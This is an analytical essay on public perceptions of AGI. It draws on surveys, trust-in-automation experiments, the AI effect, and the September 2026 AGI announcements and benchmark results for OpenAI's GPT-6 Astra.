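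People can distinguish expert-level AI from superhuman AI when somebody explains the difference. Those who read both descriptions expected superhuman AI much later, and few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to it, although they had read that many AI researchers believe this could take months or even weeks. Neither description used the term AGI, so the survey didn't measure which of the two people would connect with it.

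Bryson Gillette also tested how much people knew about what current AI can do. Among high scorers, 86 percent expected expert-level AI to arrive, compared with 59 percent of low scorers. This fits the idea that people who know little about present systems think of advanced AI as remote. But low scorers were also twice as likely to say they weren't sure, and more of them thought that someone or something would prevent expert-level AI.

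People can give much later dates when asked a concrete question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), researchers asked members of the public in April and May 2026 when an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Their median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts' answer. Most of this group had already taken an active part in earlier studies, so they may think harder about such questions than the average adult. Even so, people who saw only the term "AGI" in 2023 expected it by about 2025, 12 years before this group expected AI to reach that success rate on the software tasks.

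But detailed questions don't always produce late dates. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov about "high-level machine intelligence", defined roughly as machines that do almost every economically important task better than the median person. The chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports that respondents saw a 50 percent chance of this by 2026, far earlier than experts expected at the time. In both 2018 and 2023, Americans expected very capable machines within a few years, despite having seen many films about robots.

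### Whether people think AI is infallible

Polls about accuracy cover AI in general, not AGI. For most purposes this means existing products, since chatbots were the most common first association with AI in Pew's survey. Few people think these products are always right.

Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 US adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking how much of the time they thought they could "trust the information generated by AI". Three percent answered almost all of the time, 18 percent most of the time, 49 percent only some of the time, and 27 percent hardly ever. People who felt they knew hardly anything about AI trusted it least, and 44 percent of them answered "hardly ever".

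Trust is not quite the same as accuracy, because someone may distrust a chatbot's answers on account of the company behind it. Eom and colleagues asked about errors directly. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as these:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI may give you a wrong answer when you ask it a fact | 66% | 25% | 9% |
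| I have seen AI give me a wrong answer that sounded real | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up | 9% | 24% | 68% |

The 18 percent who think a well-written prompt always gets the truth believe in a kind of infallible machine, one that is wrong only when the user asks badly. Some of them may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, so the real share could be lower. Three quarters of respondents accept that a confident answer may be false.

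The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 US adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026 how AI would affect several areas of life over the next ten years. Only 12 percent expected a good effect on the accuracy of news and information online, and 51 percent expected a bad one. Some of this pessimism is probably about people using AI to make convincing fakes, rather than about AI making mistakes. In the centre's previous survey, in February and March, 57 percent expected AI to be good for medical research. The public as a whole thus seems to expect impressive discoveries from AI but not a more truthful internet.

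These results confirm part of premise 4 by showing that people know present systems err. They can't confirm premise 3, because someone may be sure that ChatGPT makes mistakes and equally sure that a real AGI would make none. The explanation depends on people who believe both.

Quinnipiac came closer to measuring the standard people set for a machine when it asked them to suppose it "were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading medical scans. Only 3 percent would rely on the AI alone, 14 percent on a human alone, and 81 percent wanted both. Wanting both is sensible, since each may catch the other's mistakes. But the answers suggest that most people would still want a human involved even if the AI were more accurate, so showing them that AGI need only match a person might not persuade them.

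### What people think happens inside a chatbot

In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. About 45 percent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Many chatbots can now search the web, but they still compose their replies word by word.

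People who believe that ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database might expect exact answers and see each error as a defect, which would support the explanation. But the same belief is a reason not to call it intelligent, whatever its error rate. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that finds all its replies in a giant table, and such a machine would not be intelligent however well it conversed. About two thirds of the Searchlight respondents think they are already talking to something of that kind, so they could consistently refuse to call ChatGPT an AGI even if it stopped making mistakes.

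Consciousness may matter to people as well. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives things and feels, for instance, pleasure or pain. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list for which most of the researchers thought so. The public's median estimate of the chance that any AI system already had such experience was 5 percent. People who think that AI needs subjective experience for these jobs, and that present systems probably lack it, have a reason besides wrong answers to doubt that those systems match human ability.

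The AIMS surveys complicate this, because respondents' median forecast was two years for AGI and five for sentient AI. They apparently didn't think the first AGI would have to be sentient. Perhaps they would call a machine "general" long before they trusted it to be a judge, or perhaps they had no clear idea of what AGI was.

### A survey that would settle the matter

No survey seems to have asked a representative sample of the public what "AGI" means to them. One that tested premise 3 properly could work like this:

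1. Ask people whether they have heard of artificial general intelligence, and include an invented term to catch those who claim to know everything. Pauketat and colleagues did this with three decoys, one of them a "singular classifier", when they asked which AI companies and systems people had heard of.
2. Ask those who know the term to explain it in their own words, before the questionnaire can put any ideas into their heads. Researchers would then count how many mention human ability, superhuman ability, freedom from error or consciousness.
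3. Describe a machine that can do most kinds of mental work, and ask whether it is AGI. Vary three features at random: whether it is as able as an ordinary person or better than everyone, whether it errs as often as a careful professional or never, and whether it has experiences. This makes eight versions, of which each person sees one.
4. Ask whether any present system is AGI, and why or why not.
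5. Give a random half of the respondents the modest definition, and ask everyone the previous question again.

If premise 3 is right, people in the third step will accept the machine that never errs as AGI much more readily than the one that errs occasionally. If Agüera y Arcas is right that many people have consciousness in mind, they will also be much readier to accept a machine that has experiences. The last step tests the whole explanation, because reading the definition should change the minds of people who rejected present systems for making mistakes, but not of those who distrust the companies or think a chatbot only looks things up.

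Low recognition would make such a survey expensive. If one adult in five knew the term, a poll of 2,000 people would yield only 400 usable respondents. Each feature in the third step would divide them into two groups of 200, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 10 points. Getting that just below 5 points would take a sample of about 8,000. Pollsters could save money by questioning everyone, whether or not they had heard of AGI, but would mostly learn what the words suggest to people seeing them for the first time.

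## How people judge machine errors and machine successes

Most Americans know that chatbots make mistakes. According to premise 4, these mistakes are why people won't call present systems AGI. Psychologists began studying reactions to machine errors long before ChatGPT, but they measured trust and use, and someone can stop trusting a machine without changing what they call it. Machine successes matter too, because people sometimes respond to a new ability by deciding that it never required intelligence.

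### The perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema is the expectation that a machine works without error, so that one error sharply lowers trust. Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues proposed it in 2002 after an experiment in which students looked for targets in pictures with help from an automated aid or another person. The students rated the automated aid more highly but were more likely to disregard it. The proposed explanation was that people notice a machine's mistakes because they expect none, whereas they expect other people to make mistakes.

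Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann developed the idea in a 2007 review that compared trust in machines with trust in people. A year earlier, with Frank Lacson, they had found that people lost more trust in an aid that missed easy targets than in one that missed only difficult ones. This matters for chatbots, which may solve a hard problem and then miscount the mugs in a picture.

People who hold the perfect automation schema may have high expectations of machines, or they may think that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* introduced a questionnaire that scores these beliefs separately. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that the two beliefs had little to do with each other, and that only the all-or-none belief predicted a loss of trust after errors. Films about brilliant computers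 might well raise people's expectations, but premise 4 also requires people to think of a flawed machine as a broken one.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on the subject. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read details of past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and guessed how each one had later ranked among their classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also estimated these rankings.

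Before the real task, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned how far off each one was. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and got the same feedback, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. They earned a dollar for each forecast, out of ten, that came within five percentiles of the truth.

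The model outperformed the participants, and 83 percent of those who could compare the two during practice saw this. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's average error was nearly twice the model's. They found it again when the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts instead of the participants' own. They also asked participants to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

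| Experiment | Model, before seeing any forecasts | Model, after watching it | Person, before seeing any forecasts | Person, after watching them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model or self | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airline passengers, model or self | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, model or another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

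In each row, the two "before" figures come from one group that had seen no forecasts, and the two "after" figures come from two other groups. Confidence in the model fell by up to about half a point, and confidence in the person fell by less, or not at all, although the person's mistakes were bigger. The falls were modest, and in the larger airline study, people who had watched the model make mistakes still had more confidence in it than in themselves.

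That study, with 1,036 participants, also shows what people expected before they saw anything. On average, they thought the model would give exactly the right rank for 30 of the 50 states and that they would manage 17 themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. People therefore expected far too much of the model, but they did not expect it to be infallible. People who had watched the model make forecasts expected it to get 15 right, and people who had made forecasts themselves expected to get only 8 right. Both estimates were about half those of people without that experience. People treated the model more harshly mainly in how confident they felt and what they chose, and much less in how many right answers they expected.

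Dietvorst and colleagues also considered whether people avoid algorithms because they want a chance of a forecast that is exactly right. The data did not support this, since every group thought the model was more likely than a person to make one. Among participants in the larger airline study who thought so, 63 percent of those who had not seen the model make errors bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had.

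Participants also gave another reason to prefer a person, which was that people are better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If so, a machine's mistake is likely to happen again. Control seems to matter as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly, which suggests that they don't require a machine to be infallible.

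### When people prefer the machine

Many later writers have cited these experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that this is a misreading, because participants who had not seen the model at work usually chose it. Logg and colleagues then tested trust in advice directly by asking 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. They told everyone that the answer was probably 163 pounds and let them guess again. Half read that this figure came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, since the figure was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and taking an average is a simple algorithm.

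Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice, where 0 means that they ignored it and 1 that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice labelled as coming from other people. Someone whose first guess was 20 pounds below the advice would have added 9 pounds in the first case and 6 in the second. People also preferred the algorithm's advice when forecasting hit songs and whether two people would find each other attractive. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected the opposite.

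The participants in these experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake, so the results are compatible with a version of the schema in which people trust machines at first and lose faith when the machines make mistakes. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* describes this pattern in the early reception of ChatGPT, where many users trusted its answers immediately and people found only later that it invented references.

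But other experiments did not find the high initial trust in machines that the schema predicts. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022), people received help with loan decisions, X-rays and industrial processes, and in all three settings they trusted human help more than AI or a conventional decision aid. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) used simulated X-rays and presented the helper as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most and the novice least, with the AI in between. When the helper failed, trust dropped and later recovered, and people forgave the AI as readily as the humans. If that result is typical, the schema is wrong to predict both high initial trust in machines and a sharper loss of trust when they fail.

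In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 experimental results from more than 76,000 people and found a small average bias against AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen person judging an AI will be less favourable than a randomly chosen person judging the alternative about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no bias. The bias was close to zero in the most recent years. It was strongest against robots, and weaker against AI assistants and plain algorithms.

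*MIT Sloan's Why our minds sometimes say no (2025)* describes the other review, which covered 163 studies and more than 80,000 people. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a person and didn't think the decision called for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred a human. Patients may therefore want a doctor to examine a mole even if a program is more accurate, or makes no errors at all, because they think their own circumstances matter.

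### Errors by language models

Unlike a statistical model that only outputs a number, a chatbot can give reasons for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how trust changes over several conversations. In one experiment, 263 people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. After each discussion they could change their answer, and then they learned the correct one.

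On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer either every time or half the time, depending on the group. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the adviser ended up accepting its answer. The figures for the first question come from the groups whose adviser was right half the time, so that they are comparable with those for the last question.

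| Adviser | First question | Last question, after a perfect record | Last question, after a half-right record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 50% | 51% | 45% |

After two mistakes in four questions, acceptance of GPT-5's advice had fallen 19 points, compared with 5 points for the human adviser's. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may think past behaviour predicts future behaviour better for a program than for a person. This resembles the perfect automation schema, except that a perfect record also raised acceptance for GPT-5 but not for the human adviser. Even after being wrong half the time, GPT-5 was about as persuasive as a person who had never been wrong.

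Part of the difference may come from the quality of the arguments. GPT-5 wrote messages four times as long as the human advisers did and used far more mathematics, while some human advisers defended correct answers with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was human. Most people who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but those who talked to a person guessed no better than chance, so some of them thought their adviser was an AI.

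In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave only half of the participants feedback on the correct answers. For the last question, they chose one that each person had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent, and had an LLM argue for the wrong answer. Among people who had received feedback, 67 percent gave in to an assistant with a perfect record and 21 percent to one that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

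Most conversations with chatbots resemble the version without feedback, since nobody supplies the right answer afterwards. People notice errors mainly on subjects they already know or when the answer is absurd. So the errors they see probably include many on easy tasks, the kind that did the most damage to trust in the experiment by Madhavan and colleagues.

### From lower trust to refusing a word

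None of these experiments measured whether people considered a machine intelligent, let alone AGI. The schema predicts that people will trust a machine less after an error, and perhaps use it less, but it doesn't predict what they will call it. A driver whose satnav sends them down a closed road may stop relying on it but will still call it a satnav.

Unlike "satnav", "AGI" refers to a level of ability, and errors are evidence about ability. Someone who watches a chatbot miscount four mugs may reasonably think that it can't be as capable as a person, who would count them correctly. They can reach that conclusion without expecting perfection, by comparing the machine with a person on an easy task. A small error rate can also ruin a long job, so it is sensible to be cautious about giving one to an agent even under the modest definition of AGI.

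Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. Many of them must trust it enough to find it useful, but there is no sign that they call it AGI. If people refused the word simply because they trusted machines less, the heaviest users should be the most willing to apply it, which a survey could check. Until one does, the experiments on errors support premise 4 only indirectly. They show that people sometimes judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, but it is a guess that this makes them resist the term AGI.

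### The AI effect

Some people may refuse the word for the opposite reason, that machines keep succeeding. Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, known as the AI effect, in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979). Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", although he later said he had been talking about intelligence, not AI.

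Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives several examples. Chess was a stand-in for thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and then it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. Between 2015 and 2017, AlphaGo beat the best players of Go, a more complex game. When GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, it drew little attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss such abilities as mere mechanical skills to preserve what sets humanity apart. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspected the same motive in some of those who denied that AGI had arrived.

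Psychologists have tested a version of this claim. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford. They had noticed that conversations about AlphaGo drifted towards what AI still couldn't do. They listed 20 human traits. AI shared ten of them to some degree, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that most saw a much wider gap between people and AI on the second ten.

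Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people read an article, either about the AI revolution or about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rate how essential various traits were to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human traits. The result held in further experiments, including one in which the researchers told people only that AI was improving.

Santoro and Monin called their finding "the AI Effect", but it differs somewhat from McCorduck's version, in which critics think less of an ability once a machine has it. People who had read about AI rated the traits it doesn't share as more essential to being human. Santoro and Monin had predicted that people would also play down the traits AI does share, but participants considered logic just as essential as before.

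The question also concerned what makes someone human, which is different from what makes something intelligent. A person could rate love as essential to being human and still accept a loveless machine as AGI. But if many people hear "AGI" as "an artificial person," as Agüera y Arcas's impression about souls and consciousness suggests, then reading about AI's progress could make them stricter about the word even if the machine made no errors.

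Advances in AI don't always have this effect. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines have social and emotional abilities, people credit them with a humanlike mind and then see other people, such as employees, as less human. When machines have abilities that people can't have, people see a contrast between the two instead. Chatbots have become much better at sounding warm and funny, and Santoro and Monin ask in an essay for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, whether people will eventually get used to sharing traits with machines or keep finding new ones that set them apart.

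If people withhold the term "AGI" because machines make mistakes, more of them should accept it over the next few years as mistakes become rarer. If they are protecting a boundary between humans and machines, they will keep refusing and give new reasons. Someone who complained in 2023 about invented court cases, for example, might complain in 2027 that the machine has no inner life. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the same people for their reasons every year and recording when each reason first appears.

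### Corrected tests and defensive retreats

Changing a standard after a machine meets it can be reasonable. A teacher might use a spelling test to find out which pupils read widely. If a pupil who never reads gets full marks by memorising the list, the teacher will stop relying on the test because it turned out to be a poor sign of wide reading, but their view of reading will not have changed.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it could only play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence seem to have learned something about chess, as we would expect from Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it.

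When critics drop a test that a machine has passed, they may be correcting a mistake or retreating. One way to tell is to check by some other means whether the machine has the ability the test was supposed to show. If it doesn't, the test was faulty. If it does, or if nobody checks, dropping the test is a retreat. The reason for dropping it also shouldn't disqualify people. Monin complains that critics dismiss AI as "just mimicry and pattern matching" when people learn by imitation too. Critics who say in advance what result would change their minds deserve more credit than those who do so only after the machine has passed.

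Conversation is a harder case than chess. Turing's test allowed the judge to ask about anything, so a machine that passed was supposed to have broad ability. Critics now dismiss a pass for two main reasons. The first is that weak programs such as Eugene Goostman have fooled judges. This is a good reason to distrust short, casual chats, because those programs plainly lacked broad ability. The second is that a modern chatbot only predicts text. This describes how the machine works without identifying anything it can't do, so relying on it alone is a retreat from the original standard.

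Passing for human in conversation has been a fairly good sign of breadth but a poor sign of memory. Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that pass can also write programs, answer examination questions and work in dozens of languages. However, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a judge who chats for five minutes has no chance to notice. This evidence supports repairing the test more than abandoning it. Judges could talk to the same partner every day for a month, refer back to earlier conversations, teach it something new and see whether it remembers. Critics would need to agree beforehand that passing the longer test would show what the five-minute version could not.

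## Company announcements of AGI and distrust of them

A person can be impressed by a machine and still refuse to call it AGI because they distrust whoever is using the word. The companies that announce AGI also sell models, chips or shares, so a listener may dismiss the announcement without asking how often the machine goes wrong. This explanation is the main rival to premise 4. It can be tested against the events of September 2026, when two company leaders announced AGI, specialists replied with their reasons, and testers published scores for the model in question, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

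### Altman's changing statements

Fortune (2025) reports that the promise of AGI helped OpenAI raise billions. But in January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. By then OpenAI had defined five levels of progress, and Altman said you could find people who would call each of them AGI. He hoped the levels would replace a yes-or-no question with a more specific one.

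Fortune cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff had debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. If the report is right, some staff saw an advantage in keeping the term vague.

Altman's later remarks are hard to reconcile. Windows Central reported his suggestion on one podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by". In July 2026 he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was nearly there, according to 龙's Chinese summary of the interview, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Shortly before Astra's release, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast. In the same conversation, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, he thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. He saw no significance in declaring it and preferred to talk about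 continuous progress towards superintelligence.

Sceptics can see these remarks as convenient, since a vague term lets a company claim success or promise it, whichever suits it at the time. A kinder reading is that Altman thinks the boundary is too blurred to put a date on, as he has said since 2024. Either way, people would learn little from these remarks about what the models can do.

### The announcements and the replies

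OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

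Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman personally believes the company has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he once expected a single big moment but now thinks AGI came in bits and pieces. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from just before the launch, where he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold," a prediction about public opinion that pollsters could check.

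Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further on Sunday 6 September, writing on X that "AGI has arrived." He said OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting a post that put the number at 300,000. He had already made a similar declaration at least once that year. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI might start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, but he qualified this by adding, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." Fortune (2026) points out that few AI researchers would accept Fridman's definition, because building one successful company may not take the whole range of human abilities.

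TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) suggests in its title that Huang has a commercial motive for the claim. It also reports that he called AGI a senseless milestone on an earnings call shortly before announcing that Astra had reached it.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He agreed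 with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but thought it mattered a great deal to OpenAI, which needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI was worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to go public.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. If it means outperforming people at economically valuable work, she argued, somebody has to decide what counts as valuable, and wages and regulation already shape the answer. If it means being "generally smarter than humans", she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She concluded that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", and that without a stable definition the evidence can't show that Astra has reached AGI.

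All three critics thought the word served a commercial purpose, but each also gave a reason that didn't depend on the announcer's motives. Walsh's is close to premise 4, since he expects errors on easy tasks. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave Roytburg a similar reason. He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but "I had to sit there babysitting it for three hours." Halperin calls the models astounding but denies that they are AGI. He objects to their unreliability and doesn't ask for perfection.

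### What distrust can explain

Distrust of a speaker is a reason to ignore the announcement, but not usually a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is AGI, and the company's president announces that it is. The listener thinks the president would say this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. The chance should rise to only about 27 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.66). If the same announcement came from a tester who would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false, the chance should rise to about 69 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.26).

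Distrust can explain why Huang's post persuaded few sceptics, but not why they were sceptical in the first place. Chatbot errors are one possible reason. The two explanations are compatible. A listener could reject the term AGI because they have seen a chatbot make mistakes, and keep rejecting it because they don't believe the people who say this has changed.

Investors are a useful comparison because they lose money if dislike of a speaker clouds their judgment. Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent on the first trading day after Huang's post. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 percent, and the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI were the ones that gained. Investors seem to have been responding to a strong product, and nothing suggests that the term AGI affected their decisions.

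Halperin prefers to look at real (after-inflation) interest rates. He argues that if people expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, those rates would rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of growth. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. He also cites a paper by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests investors were disappointed. They might equally have been alarmed, since he also told Roytburg that fear of AI could lead investors to buy government bonds, which would also lower yields. And bond prices reflect growth, so they are evidence about AGI only if a system must transform the economy to count as AGI.

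### Astra's scores

A low opinion of Brockman or Huang doesn't settle whether they were right. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with its competitors on dozens of tests. These are some of the more telling results:

| Test | What it covers | Astra | Best listed model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5) |
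| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer, with partial credit | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | long tasks for agents | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | work through typed commands | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| AutomationBench | office work across several programs | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert-level exam questions | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

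Astra can do mathematics beyond exam questions, and helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240. It also uses a computer faster than its predecessor, taking about 40 minutes per OSWorld task instead of 75. But unlike an ordinary office worker, it can handle mathematics that few people can follow, yet fails more than half of the office tasks in AutomationBench.

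OpenAI gives no human scores for these office tests, so 41.4 percent doesn't show whether Astra is better or worse than a person. OpenAI's economic definition of AGI depends on that comparison. The company has a test that makes it, GDPval, in which professionals judge a model's work against that of other professionals, but EconoTimes (2026) noted at the end of October that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for Astra.

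Astra was also not far ahead of its rivals. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives index scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general scores should probably say the same of Fable 5.1, though Anthropic's chief executive avoids the term.

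The AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI presented a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had helped put it into a form that a computer could check. A company may have systems that together can do nearly anything, even though none of them is general.

### Two scores on the same test

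Astra's most quoted result is 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize published that score alongside one of 62.7 percent for the same model on the same games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model.

A model like Astra reasons privately before each move. ARC Prize's standard harness lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write down. A person playing chess under similar conditions would forget their reasoning after every move and have to rely on brief notes. The second harness, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models, preserves the private reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations to make room for more.

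Memory affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on how hard testers set it to reason. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. It also finished faster and processed about half as much text on the games it solved with both harnesses.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for the company's own harness. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The harness contains no knowledge of the games, and people remember their own reasoning as they play, so the higher figure, 99.9 percent, is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The Next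 Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only half right to present that figure as a product of the software. Even the lower figure is far above Sol's 7.8 percent in the launch table.

ARC Prize keeps its standard harness because the harness treats every company's model alike and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Astra falls short if AGI has to be a property of the model alone, but it has passed this test if AGI can belong to the model together with its software, which is what customers use. It needed about half as many moves per level, on average, as the typical human player.

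A full run with OpenAI's features cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize's definition concerns how much experience a learner needs and doesn't take cost into account. Joscha Bach's objection that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need so much computing power still applies.

### How long a task Astra can finish

Huxiu gave two figures for Astra, 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate and 70 minutes at 80 percent. These "time horizons" describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can run by itself. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success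 from the human time. A 12-hour horizon at 50 percent means the model should succeed about half the time at work that would take an expert 12 hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster.

The experts start each task without prior context, as a new employee would. The tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems whose answers a computer can check. METR warns that most jobs are messier. The figures don't measure whether Astra could run a school or calm an angry customer.

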